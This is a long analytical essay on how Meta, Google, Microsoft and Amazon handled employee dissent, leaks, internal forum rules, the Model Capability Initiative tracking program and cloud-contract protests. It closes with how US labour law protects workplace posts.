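Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a 200-person team that protected against election interference, according to Fortune (2021). She left in May 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers say she opened them on Workplace while working from home and photographed them. The lawyers gave copies to Congress, and 17 US news organizations, including CBS News, reviewed redacted versions. The files contained research, presentations and employees' comments.

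Some of the comments date from 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. Nieman Lab quotes an employee who complained on Workplace that the company's leaders had acted weakly for years. The employee had been reading farewell posts from respected colleagues who could not in good conscience stay at a company that did so little about the harm its platform caused. Facebook then locked Trump's account for 24 hours. In a magazine article reposted by Disqus Refugees, another employee asks whether anyone thought the ban was meaningful and accuses leaders of overriding research-based policy decisions.

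If that accusation is right, Facebook's executives already had the research and decided not to act on it, so more readers on Workplace would not have helped unless they could put pressure on those executives. In a later review, the company agreed with the critics on one point, that it had not acted forcefully enough against the "Stop the Steal" movement in the weeks after the election. Former employees also say that management largely disbanded the Civic Integrity team because it was tired of the team's criticism. That would have shown other teams what to expect if they were as critical.

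The person Newton interviewed had worked on integrity (Facebook's term for its work against harms such as misinformation) and thought the press had misread many of the documents. Most were posts and comment threads, which people unfamiliar with Workplace could easily mistake for formal findings. This warning is fair for any single post, but it applies less to the research reports or to complaints that many employees made separately.

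### Closing the integrity groups

In October 2021 Facebook told employees that it was tightening access to some discussion groups, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. The company made groups on platform safety and election protection private. An engineering director's announcement, quoted in The Independent, cited an increase in "Integrity-related leaks in recent months". Facebook said it had been planning the change for months, so Haugen's leaks may have hastened it without being the only cause.

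IT World Canada's *Facebook Makes Some Message Boards Private To Stop Leaks* reprints Facebook's reasons for the change. The company said leaks made the teams less effective, hurt their morale, led people to misunderstand complex topics, and could put employees who worked on sensitive subjects at risk from outsiders. The risk to employees deserves particular weight because leaked posts at Google had led to threats against the people who wrote them, and someone who studies extremist groups could face worse threats.

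The Verge Today's *Meta facebook leak lockdown* (2021) describes the new system, the Integrity Umbrella, which kept a list of employees in the integrity division and automatically allowed them to join the private groups. Several employees pointed out that this wouldn't have stopped Haugen, who worked in integrity herself. It did, however, reduce the number of people who could copy a document. The system mostly shut out people in other divisions, including those who built the features the research was about. An engineer about to change how the news feed ranks posts may need a study of misinformation more than another integrity researcher does, but she can't request it if she doesn't know it exists.

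The company also asked for further checks on research reports before they were shared, even in private groups. It told some researchers to separate what their data could support from their own opinions, and to get approval from more managers before starting a project. Separating data from opinion is good practice, and it addresses the worry about misunderstanding. Requiring more approvals is riskier, because a manager can turn down a study of his own product before anyone knows what it would find.

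### The Community Engagement Expectations

In addition to limiting what employees could read by making groups private, Meta limited what they could discuss. It restricted political debate on Workplace in 2020. In June 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion, Meta told employees not to discuss the decision openly.

On 6 December 2022 it replaced such case-by-case orders with a general code, the Community Engagement Expectations, or CEE. Robison (2022), in *Meta bans staff from discussing ‘very disruptive’ topics*, describes the announcement by Lori Goler, Meta's head of people. The code asked employees to focus on the company's mission, work with respect and protect company information. It also banned subjects that Goler said had been very disruptive in the past:

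| Area | Examples of banned subjects |
|---|---|
| Health | Abortion, whether vaccines work |
| Law | Pending legislation |
| Politics | Elections, political movements |
| Weapons | Owning weapons, the right to own them |

Employees could still discuss these subjects if their job required it, and the company could post about them when they concerned Meta. The rules did not cover what employees wrote on outside social media. Goler acknowledged that Meta would "no longer allow for every type of expression at work", but thought this was right for the long-term health of its internal community.

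A list is clearer than the guidelines Google published in 2019, which discouraged "raging" political debates. Employees know beforehand what they can't post, and moderators have less room to favour one side. Meta could also reasonably decide that its tens of thousands of employees didn't need to debate guns at work.

However, several of these subjects were also part of Meta's business. Facebook decides how to handle false claims about vaccines and elections on a platform with billions of users. The exception for job duties protected employees who handled those claims, but an open forum is useful partly because someone from another team may notice what the specialists missed. A video engineer who saw false election claims spreading through a feature she maintained would have to decide whether reporting this in a companywide group was part of her job. The later rules might have prohibited the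 question an employee asked in January 2021 about whether a 24-hour lock was a meaningful ban.

The ban on discussing pending legislation creates a similar problem for AI. Unless the question counted as part of her work, an engineer could not ask colleagues whether Meta could comply with a proposed law on AI testing. Meta's lawyers and lobbyists could discuss the bill freely, but they might not know how the tests run.

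### A deleted letter and a locked account

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and war followed in Gaza, a group of Meta employees wrote an open letter asking the company to acknowledge the Palestinians who had died and to be transparent about censorship internally and on its platforms. Saima Akhter, a data scientist who co-wrote the letter, said that nearly 500 employees signed it and nearly 100 added personal accounts. *Meta employee calls out ‘toxic’ rules* (Royle, 2024) reports her claim that Meta's leaders deleted the letter, including copies in employees' drives and email, and never addressed it again.

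Akhter also said that Meta investigated her for "speaking up for Palestine" and locked her out of its internal systems for two months. She returned to work in 2024 and was still asking what the company had been investigating. Royle's article includes no reply from Meta, so the company may have had another reason.

The letter combined a political statement with a complaint about the product. Human Rights Watch had accused Meta of "systemic and global" censorship of content that supported Palestinians, while Meta said it had removed more than 795,000 pieces of content for breaking its rules on dangerous organizations. Meta's engineers and data scientists were well placed to check whether its systems were deleting posts that broke no rule. If Akhter's account is accurate, the company removed everything when it could have asked staff to resubmit the part about moderation errors, with examples.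 Deleting copies from people's own drives goes much further than keeping a heated subject off a shared forum, because it also destroys the signers' record of what they had asked for.

### The posts about Dana White

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced on Workplace that Dana White was joining the board. White ran the UFC, a martial arts company, and had been filmed slapping his wife in a nightclub. Some employees welcomed him or made jokes. One found it "disheartening" that colleagues were celebrating a man who had assaulted his wife, and others asked how Meta had judged his conduct.

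Meta's Internal Community Relations team deleted several comments criticizing new board member Dana White. According to 404 Media's *Facebook Deletes Internal Employee Criticism of New Board Member Dana White*, a team member said that colleagues had flagged the comments and that the CEE did not permit "insulting, criticizing, or antagonizing" colleagues or board members. Meta also deleted some posts that asked why it was deleting criticism. The same week, Zuckerberg announced looser rules for what the public could say on Facebook and Instagram.

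In HR Brew's *Meta is changing its content moderation guidelines and fact-checking systems*, a spokesperson said the company had left other critical posts and comments in place, and that the CEE helped minimize disruption so employees could stay focused and productive. Several employees said their deleted comments hadn't broken the rules.

Meta didn't delete every dissenting post. On the same forum, an employee asked how the new public rules reflected the company's values and which LGBT groups it had consulted, and someone from the policy team replied that Meta's core values had not changed. But to judge whether the moderators were fair, someone would have to compare the deleted comments with the surviving ones, and employees who tried to do so on Workplace risked having their own posts deleted. Meta could have published a log giving the rule and reason for each deletion without repeating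 any insults.

The rule, as the moderator described it, is also very broad. Criticizing a colleague is different from insulting one, and safety reviews depend on criticism. Protecting board members is harder to justify than protecting colleagues, because directors supervise the executives and can stop a dangerous project. An employee who thought a director had a financial interest in releasing a model early could hardly explain the problem without criticizing him.

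Employees complained about such limits in a Workplace group called "Let's Fix Meta". When one of them objected that people could neither discuss nor appeal policy decisions, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, answered, "You should quit if you feel that way, I mean it", according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Says "Commit or Just Leave"*. In Hirschman's terms, the employee had asked for voice and Bosworth offered exit. Bosworth wanted people who lost an argument to commit to the company's direction anyway, which a large company needs to some extent, but this employee was complaining about having no way to argue at all.

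Meta's leaders thought that leaks were making them less open. Zuckerberg told an all-hands meeting in January 2025, "Everything I say leaks. And it sucks, right?", according to a leaked recording. Fortune (2025) reports that he said he wanted to be able to talk openly, and that a memo threatening to dismiss leakers also reached the press. The company fired roughly 20 people for leaking in early 2025. By then its rules gave employees fewer ways to pursue grievances internally, which probably made some of them more willing to contact reporters.

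### Keystrokes for training AI

In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), a program for recording how its US employees used their work computers. The program logged keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks in approved applications, and took periodic screenshots. Meta wanted AI agents to learn everyday actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu. It said it would use the data only to train AI, not to judge anyone's performance.

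The most popular comment under the announcement began "This makes me super uncomfortable" and asked how to opt out. Bosworth replied that nobody could opt out on a company laptop, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. A cybersecurity engineer then asked how Meta would protect the data. Bosworth answered that the information was "tightly controlled", according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*.

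Within weeks of the launch, the engineer had raised the right question in front of colleagues with an executive who could act on it. The engineer received an assurance that most readers couldn't check. A more useful answer would have said which database held the recordings and who had permission to open it, so another engineer could have tested the answer the same day.

In early May employees began circulating the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*. It says that employees asked about privacy reviews, including the special reviews that Meta requires for employee data, but did not receive a completed one. It calls the planned safeguards vague and claims that executives could opt out. It predicts that the program would inevitably collect social security numbers and health information, and warns of "potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". It also cites an incident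 that March in which an employee followed wrong instructions from an AI agent and exposed sensitive user data.

Employees demanded that Meta promise not to collect such data for AI training at all, and they signed with their names and job titles although Meta was about to lay off some 8,000 people. On 12 May others left flyers in meeting rooms, in bathrooms and on vending machines, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). The flyers cited US labour law, which protects some organizing of this kind. Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US* reports that Meta took down some of the flyers but left many of those in bathrooms up for longer. Nearly 20,000 people viewed one engineer's internal post against the program.

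The reported number of signatures rose from more than 1,500 to more than 1,600 and later to more than 1,800. A count of 1,600 is only about 2 percent of the nearly 79,000 people who worked at Meta before the layoffs, though the program applied only to those in the United States. The number is hard to interpret because the layoffs must have frightened some people out of signing, while others may have signed for fear that Meta would use their recorded work to replace them.

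### What stopped the recording

In early June, after weeks of protest, Meta announced that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and could request an exemption from the whole program. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* quotes a memo in which the company said it remained confident in its privacy protections, which had gone through "several layers of risk review". It said it had listened to concerns about personal data, battery life and control over the recording. The petition and the wider protest were largely responsible for these changes, since Bosworth had ruled out any opt-out in April. Press reports may have helped. Reuters journalists Paul and Singh recall that the agency reported in May that the program stored its data unencrypted and collected more than Meta had first described, which worried employees. The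 organizers still wanted Meta to scrap MCI entirely.

Meanwhile, the data was open to the whole company. According to Outlook Business, Meta vice president Stephane Kasriel said that the company discovered the flaw on 18 June but that its first patch failed to secure the data. An employee filed an SEV, Meta's term for a high-priority security incident report. On 22 June, Meta said it would pause the program while it investigated. Paul and Singh report that the exposed material included private conversations, full prompts to AI tools and performance information. The internal notice referred to 45,000 database tables, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*.

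Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth told staff that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review and promised to share the findings. One employee titled a post "MCI Data: Not So Tightly Controlled".

Engadget's *Meta is ‘pausing’ employee tracking program* attributes the pause to the data exposure, not to employees' displeasure. The dates support this. The petition had circulated for more than six weeks without stopping the recording, and Meta announced the pause soon after the SEV. Employees had warned in the petition that a breach could happen, and the SEV documented an actual one. Meta also had to deal with the SEV because it was part of a formal escalation route, but it did not have to answer the petition.

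The protest may still have influenced how Meta reacted. The company first tried to patch the flaw without stopping the program. Once the exposure became widely known inside the company, Meta had to explain the failure to thousands of people who remembered the warning and the "tightly controlled" reply. WIRED's sources said Meta had soon marked the incident as closed, which probably means engineers had secured the data. Yet the program was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). If the data was already secure, fear of another revolt, the continuing investigation or a lawsuit might explain the pause of nearly three months.

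A privacy review evidently existed by June, but the program in use didn't meet the review's standards. The people arguing over whether Meta had done a review also overlooked this fault. Anyone who wanted to prevent the breach needed to compare the working system with the review, and the petitioners couldn't because they hadn't received one. If Meta had posted the review in April, an engineer who noticed that the tables were open would have known at once that something was wrong.

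In July, Bosworth said the petitioners had "made the entire company worse", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers*, which cites a recording released by the workers' advocacy group More Perfect Union. NDTV reports that he thought they had meant to help but had made it harder for Meta to change. Meta hasn't commented publicly on the recording. Weeks of protest over every new tool would slow a company down, and the petition's absolute demand left little room to negotiate better safeguards. But its warning about security had already proved correct, and an executive who wants employees to report the next flaw early has reason to acknowledge that.

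The petitioners didn't get the permanent ban they wanted. Meta says it has only suspended MCI and that participation would be voluntary if the program returned. The people who asked in April how to opt out would then be able to do so, though it is unclear whether the petition or the breach did more to bring about the change.

### Messages for AI agents to read

In September 2026 Meta began moving about 70,000 employees from Google Chat to Slack. It had replaced its own chat tool, Workchat, with Google's a year earlier, according to CzechCrunch's *Chybné rozhodnutí, které ovlivní 70 tisíc zaměstnanců*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, admitted that choosing Google Chat had been a mistake. He explained that Slack was "the strongest platform available today for agents", according to The Next Web's *Meta is dropping Google Chat for Slack*.

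AI agents on a chat platform can search and summarize messages and use what they find to do other work. They have more information to use when they can read more messages, so some executives now want employees to write in public channels. Mint carried a *Wall Street Journal* report on this in August 2026. At Zapier, a company that automates office tasks, chief executive Wade Foster had his executives compete to send the largest share of their messages in public channels. He reached 79 percent, and his marketing chief reached 98 percent. The founder of another software company said he had "gone to war" against private messages. Meta is not among the companies in the report, and moving to Slack doesn't by itself make anyone's private messages public.

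When someone has a safety doubt, an agent could find the relevant messages and colleagues, which people do badly on their own. Suppose Ines asks an agent whether any recent test had gaps in its monitoring. It could find last month's message from the colleague with the same problem, even in a channel she has never opened. It could also alert the person who wrote the monitoring software, who might otherwise miss her post among thousands of others.

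That would require someone to set the agent up to look for doubts. At ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, an agent turns updates from the 100 most relevant public channels into a podcast for employees' commutes. The podcast might leave out a doubt raised in a small technical channel. Foster also accepts that colleagues will leave many messages unread, because people increasingly write them for machines. An engineer could then post a warning where everyone can see it and reasonably believe she has told the company, even though no person has read it.

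Employees are also likely to be less candid. Mathijs De Vaan, who studies organizations at Berkeley's business school, told the *Journal* that employees can brainstorm freely in private messages and that public ones could stifle this. He cited no measurement, but his opinion fits what Bernstein saw in a phone factory, where workers hid their better methods when others were watching. Agents give employees another reason for caution, because a manager could use one to collect everything Ines had written against his projects, including the doubts that turned out to be wrong, in a minute instead of days.

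Companies could reduce this risk by letting small teams discuss unfinished ideas in channels that agents can't search, and asking them to post in public whatever they can't resolve. They could also forbid managers to use agents to look up an employee's past criticism, but employees would have to trust that managers were following the rule. At Meta, Bosworth told employees that the MCI data was tightly controlled, and about two months later they learned that anyone in the company could open it.

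## Protests over cloud contracts at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's employees were objecting to a program on their own laptops, and within weeks of their petition they learned how it had gone wrong. Employees of cloud companies seldom learn as much about what customers do with their services. These companies rent out storage, computing power and AI services, and they usually promise not to look at what customers put there. An engineer who suspects a customer of using these services to harm people may have little evidence except news reports.

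Employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft have protested over cloud services for the Israeli government, and each company has dismissed some of them. The dismissed employees' actions ranged from occupying an executive's office to posting on Slack.

### Project Nimbus and the sit-ins

Google and Amazon share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud and AI services (Alba and Love, 2024). The contract began in 2021. Axios' *Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024) traces the protests of April 2024 to long-standing discontent among workers at both companies, who claimed that Israel was using the services to harm Palestinians. They called their group No Tech for Apartheid.

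News of the contract spread unevenly inside Google. Zelda Montes had worked there since 2022 but first heard of Nimbus about six months before the protests (Kerr, 2024, *Google worker says the company is ‘silencing our voices’*). In 2018, thousands of employees had learned of Project Maven from a single post within days. By the autumn of 2023 Google had restricted TGIF, so employees had fewer ways to question Nimbus in front of the whole company than Maven's opponents had. Better forums might not have prevented the sit-ins, though, because the protesters opposed the contract itself, and Google could have held regular debates about it and still kept it.

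On 16 April 2024, employees sat in for nearly ten hours at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Some occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, until police removed them. They streamed the arrests live, and rallies outside the company's offices drew hundreds of people, according to Newsio (2024). The next day Google dismissed 28 employees.

Chris Rackow, Google's head of global security, told staff that the protesters "took over office spaces, defaced our property, and physically impeded the work" of colleagues, as SiliconANGLE's *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel* (2024) reports. These charges concern conduct rather than opinions, and a company could reasonably dismiss someone for occupying an executive's office for ten hours, whatever the complaint. The employees called their dismissal illegal retaliation,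 according to HR Grapevine's *Google fires 28 employees for protest against Israel contract* (2024). That claim would be strongest for anyone who had helped the protest without occupying office space. Rackow wrote that Google had dismissed employees "found to be involved", which could include such people.

The month before, Google fired an employee who had protested against Nimbus during a company presentation, according to The Verge's *Google fires 28 employees after sit-in protest over Israel cloud contract*. This case is harder to classify because the employee occupied no office but did take time from the speaker and the audience. Colleagues probably learned not to interrupt if Google had left alone the people who raised the contract politely, or not to mention Nimbus at all if those people's careers had suffered too. Outsiders mostly hear about the dramatic cases because polite questions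 seldom make the news.

Google gave up Maven but kept Nimbus, perhaps partly because Nimbus was worth far more. Google's share of the Maven deal was $15 million, while Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion, split between Google and Amazon. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote to both companies about the Nimbus contract and their human rights promises in 2024 and again in 2025. Neither gave a substantive answer, and Amazon didn't acknowledge the request.

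Employees also argued about contract terms they may never have seen. In the autumn of 2025, The Guardian reported that Israel's cloud deals with Google and Amazon included a secret way to alert the Israeli government when a foreign legal order sought its data. According to GeekWire, Amazon replied that it had no process for getting around its duty to keep such orders confidential. By May 2026, Israel had recently moved some of its defence cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes summarized in JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*.

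### Microsoft's email filter

Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and lost, but it sold cloud and AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense under separate contracts. A group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud platform, campaigned against these contracts. In the spring of 2025 several employees interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, and in May protesters disrupted its Build developer conference. By late September Microsoft had fired five employees in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*. As at Google, the fired employees had done more than post and email.

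Microsoft's restriction on email affected many more employees. On 21 May, during the week of its Build developer conference, staff noticed that some of their emails weren't arriving. They sent each other test emails and found that the problem affected those containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" and "genocide". Some emails arrived hours late and others never arrived, The Intercept (2025) reported.

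Microsoft confirmed that it was trying to reduce what it called "politically focused emails" (Nolan, 2025, *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’*). It described the change as a way to limit mass messages unrelated to work, according to Quartz. It also said that employees could choose to join a forum for political messages (Fast Feed, *Microsoft blocks emails that contain ‘Palestine’ after employee protests*).

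The company had a good argument for protecting employees from unwanted messages. People can ignore a message board, but a mass email arrives among their ordinary work, and someone with relatives in Israel or Gaza may not want to read about the war several times a day. Moving the discussion to a forum that people choose to join protects them without forbidding anyone to speak. But it probably also removes most of the pressure on management, because those who join are likely to care about the subject already, and an executive responsible for the contract can stay out.

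A word filter is much harder to defend than a limit on the number of recipients, which would have stopped mass emails on any subject. A word filter can also catch a private question to one manager, the kind of dissent that bothers colleagues least. Six days before employees discovered the filter, Microsoft published a statement with "Gaza" in its title, so anyone who emailed a colleague about that statement could have triggered the filter.

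The filter blocked emails without notifying senders, which was worse for anyone with a serious concern. When a moderator deletes a post, the person who wrote it can usually see that it is gone. An employee whose email is blocked without notice may think her manager read her warning and chose to ignore it, when he has no idea that anyone is worried. If Microsoft had returned blocked messages with an explanation, she could at least have spoken to him in person.

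### Two reviews and two answers

Employees got Microsoft to look into the contracts. Microsoft (2025) said on 15 May that it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm after employees and the public raised concerns about press reports on Israel's use of its technology. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. They also found no sign that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms of service.

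The statement shows that staff had been asking specifically about surveillance. Microsoft replied that militaries typically use their own or defence suppliers' software for such work, and that it had supplied no such software.

On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit this. Nine days later the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, saying the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations".

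Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees the result of the review on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore cut off specific subscriptions. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources included people outside Microsoft with information that the company "could not access" because of its privacy commitments to customers.

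According to Microsoft, The Guardian's article led to the second review, and evidence from that review led to the decision. Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject but didn't give their protests as a reason. A company wouldn't want to reward people who interrupt its conferences, so his omission doesn't prove that the protests had no effect. They may have made the article riskier to ignore, but they had failed to end the contract in the months before the article appeared.

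Customer privacy can't fully explain why the first review missed the problem, because Covington followed the same rule in the second review and never looked at the customer's files. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, documents, emails and chat messages. In May, Microsoft had admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on competitors' clouds, but the storage in the Netherlands was on Microsoft's cloud.

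The first reviewers could presumably have searched the same business records, but they may have asked too generally whether anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people. The second review could start from one military unit and one kind of data. Employees had suspected surveillance by May, but apparently couldn't say who was storing what, or where. If so, another thousand employees asking about it would have added pressure but wouldn't have shown the reviewers where to look.

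Some people inside Microsoft may have known more. In May 2026 Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Alon Haimovich, the subsidiary's head, left after four years, and several managers reportedly left too, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment on the reported investigation. If the report is right, a few people in Israel had the useful facts, and the employees in the United States who argued about the contract had hardly any of them.

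In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), Microsoft promised to re-examine how it manages security clearances in certain countries outside the United States and to make sure that employees understand them. An employee with a clearance from a foreign government may be legally unable to tell headquarters what she has seen, let alone post it for all employees to read. The summary doesn't say that this happened in Israel.

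Microsoft ended only part of the work. It still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation, and it helps protect Israel from cyberattacks. The summary also cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor. Maven had likewise continued under other contractors after Google left. Globes expected the ministry to seek renewal of its main Microsoft contracts later in 2026, probably on a smaller scale.

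### A reporting channel for misuse of technology

In November 2025 Smith announced a new section of Microsoft's Integrity Portal, where employees could already report misconduct, legal concerns or security problems. The section, called "Trusted Technology Review", is for reporting practices that may violate the company's policies on developing and deploying technology. Smith wrote in his memo, which GeekWire printed in full, that employees can report anonymously and that the usual ban on retaliation applies.

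The portal's team follows up on each report and passes information to other teams where appropriate. Microsoft planned to explain the channel in its annual staff training in the financial year that began in July 2026. It also promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them and to give employees clearer guidance on when to escalate a question.

One advantage of a confidential channel over an open forum at a cloud company is that it protects customers' information. Suppose an engineer in the Netherlands notices that a foreign military unit is storing an enormous volume of audio. Posting this on a company-wide board would reveal a customer's business to thousands of people, and the customer could fairly complain even if it had done nothing wrong. If the engineer reports it through the portal instead, only the people who handle the report see it, and they can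 check the contract. The strongest argument for open discussion is that an unknown colleague may have the missing fact, but this argument is weaker when the company has promised the customer not to share the facts.

The channel is also limited to practices that may break a policy, so an engineer who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no obvious way to use it. Neither the memo nor the summary sets a deadline or commits Microsoft to telling the employee the outcome. The Guardian relied partly on sources outside Microsoft, who couldn't have used an employee portal.

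Little is known about its use. The June 2026 summary gives no number of reports and no example of one that changed a decision. The closest thing to evidence is a shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a social justice group. It cites a February 2026 Guardian article for the claim that Microsoft employees filed internal ethics reports over fears that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using the company's cloud for mass surveillance. The proposal doesn't identify the channel they used. Microsoft said it did not believe that the agency was doing this. Since May 2025, employees have had a reason to ask what such a belief is based on. The company could answer without naming customers by saying which records it had checked.

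The shareholders behind the proposal want the board to report on how well Microsoft detects such misuse. They argue that its checks are ineffective because a newspaper, not Microsoft, found the problem in Israel. That is a fair criticism of the first review, but it rests on only one case. A yearly count of reports to the new channel, with the number that led Microsoft to change or end a service, would be better evidence of whether the checks have improved. A low count would still be ambiguous, like the low error counts in Edmondson's hospital units.

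ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reports that a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, and called on his colleagues to act because they build the technology. Microsoft had cut off some of the unit's services nine months earlier. He and many of the protesters objected to any work for the Israeli military, and a channel for reporting policy breaches can't resolve that objection.

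### Slack posts and an open letter at Amazon

Amazon's dispute comes closest of these to punishment for speech alone. In September 2025, Ahmed Shahrour, a Palestinian software engineer in the company's Whole Foods business in Seattle, wrote a letter demanding that Amazon end its contracts with the Israeli government. He emailed chief executive Andy Jassy and other senior leaders, according to GeekWire, and posted the letter in dozens of Slack channels. Within hours Amazon shut down his accounts and suspended him with pay, he told The Washington Post in an article that Newstalk ZB carried. Several of his messages disappeared from Slack, NDTV reports. He then handed out flyers against Nimbus.

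Amazon fired him in October. It said he had "misused company resources" by posting numerous messages about the conflict that were unrelated to work, and it denied firing him for his political views, according to Calcalist. In the dismissal email, Amazon also accused him of making statements intended to "threaten, intimidate, coerce or interfere with" senior leaders and colleagues, according to NDTV's *Amazon Fires Employee Who Protested Companys Ties to Israel*.

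These are separate charges. Posting the same letter in dozens of channels resembles the mass emails at Microsoft, because people who joined a channel to discuss their work got a political demand instead. Amazon could have left one copy in a suitable channel and deleted the rest. The charge that the letter was unrelated to work is less convincing, since it was about a contract Amazon had signed. The charge of threats is the most serious, and if true it would justify dismissal whatever the subject. But "interfere" could cover almost any pressure on an executive, and outsiders would need to see the messages to judge. Palmer reports in *Amazon fires employee for protesting company's work with Israel* that in September Amazon had attributed the suspension to the employee's Slack posts criticizing its ties to Israel.

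Jassy would already have known about Nimbus, so Shahrour's letter could only put pressure on him. An engineer with a technical doubt is in a different position, but she may not be sure of that. To warn several teams about the same fault, she also has to post in several channels, and she has just seen a colleague lose his job after doing so.

In 2019, more than 8,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter asking Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to cut carbon emissions. Fortune (2020) reported that in January 2020 more than 300 employees publicly criticized Amazon's climate record under their names and job titles, despite a policy that they said put their jobs at risk. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group behind the 2020 protest, published another open letter, about AI, in late November 2025.

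The new letter criticizes what Amazon Employees for Climate Justice call an "aggressive rollout" of AI. It accuses Amazon of abandoning its climate goals to build AI, making employees use the technology while planning to cut their jobs, and helping to create a more militarized surveillance state. According to Fortune (2025), more than 1,000 employees, from cashiers to IT technicians, had signed within about a week, but the published letter didn't name them. The signers were roughly one in 1,500 of Amazon's about 1.53 million employees.

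The change from named critics in 2020 to unnamed ones in 2025 suggests that employees had become more afraid. Shahrour's dismissal a month earlier may have contributed, although job cuts alone would explain the fear. Executives can't tell from an anonymous list whether the people who build Amazon's AI systems share the concern, and they can't ask them for details.

The group's letter demands more AI working groups that include non-managers (Fortune, 2026), which would address that problem. An engineer in one of these could explain a doubt to the people making the decision, without posting it in dozens of channels or going to the press. In June 2026, members of the group behind the letter took their criticism of AI data centres to a public hearing in Seattle.

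## What labour law protects: Apple's Slack rules and Google's settlement

A US company that fires an engineer for a Slack post about pay is probably breaking the law, because Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions. An engineer who loses his job after posting about the company's customers, as one did at Amazon, has a much weaker case. The constitutional right to free speech helps neither engineer, because it restrains the government and not private employers.

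### What Section 7 covers

The Act applies to most private-sector employees, with or without a union. *Employee Rights*, a guide by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, lists independent contractors and supervisors among the workers the Act excludes. A senior researcher who assigns and directs other people's work could count as a supervisor, so some of the people who know most about a risky test may have no protection.

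To be protected, an employee's action must be concerted and must concern employees' terms and conditions of employment. Concerted action usually involves two or more employees, but one person's action can also qualify if they are speaking for colleagues, passing on a group's complaint or trying to start group action. A forum post that asks others to join in can therefore be concerted before anyone has replied.

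Complaining to a coworker is not enough on its own to gain legal protection. CalChamber describes a 2019 case in which an employee complained to a coworker that a customer was wasting his time. The labour board found no sign that others shared the concern and let the dismissal stand.

According to NLRB's *Concerted Activity*, employees can also lose protection by saying something egregiously offensive or knowingly and maliciously false, or by publicly disparaging the employer's products without connecting this to a labour dispute. An honest mistake doesn't count as a malicious falsehood, so the Act is more lenient than Google's 2019 guidelines, which told staff to speak with "good information".

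Here is how three posts on an open forum would probably fare:

| Post | Is it group action? | Is it about working conditions? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two colleagues earn more than I do for the same job. Who wants to compare pay?" | Yes, it invites others to join | Yes | Protected |
| "Please sign our letter asking the chief executive to cancel the army contract." | Yes | Not as written | Probably unprotected |
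| "I doubt this weekend's test has enough monitoring. Who is responsible for it?" | Unclear, since the writer may be asking only for herself | No | Probably unprotected |

The labour board treats wages as a vital condition of employment and talk about them as a common first step towards organizing. The law usually also protects a post protesting against a colleague's dismissal, because everyone who reads it works for the same employer and could be dismissed too.

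The letter about the army contract is clearly a joint effort, but it concerns what a customer will do with the software. The signers would have a better claim if they asked for a right to refuse work on the project, or protested because the company had disciplined a colleague for objecting. It is uncertain how the labour board would treat the original letter.

The third post is the one Ines might write. The nearest precedent is a 2004 case in which nursing home staff complained to their employer about patients' living conditions. According to the encyclopedia entry *Protected concerted activity*, those complaints were unprotected because they weren't for the mutual aid of employees. Like the patients, most of the people a badly monitored model might harm are not employees. The labour board's guide mentions employees discussing "safety concerns", but this presumably means dangers to the employees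 themselves.

Sixty thumbs-up would help Ines show that colleagues share her doubt, but the doubt would still be about public safety. She and her team would be better protected if they complained that the plan leaves one of them on call all weekend without extra pay. She therefore has a legal reason to add a complaint about working hours to her safety warning, but doing so makes the warning easier to mistake for a pay dispute.

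### Rules for company systems and company speech

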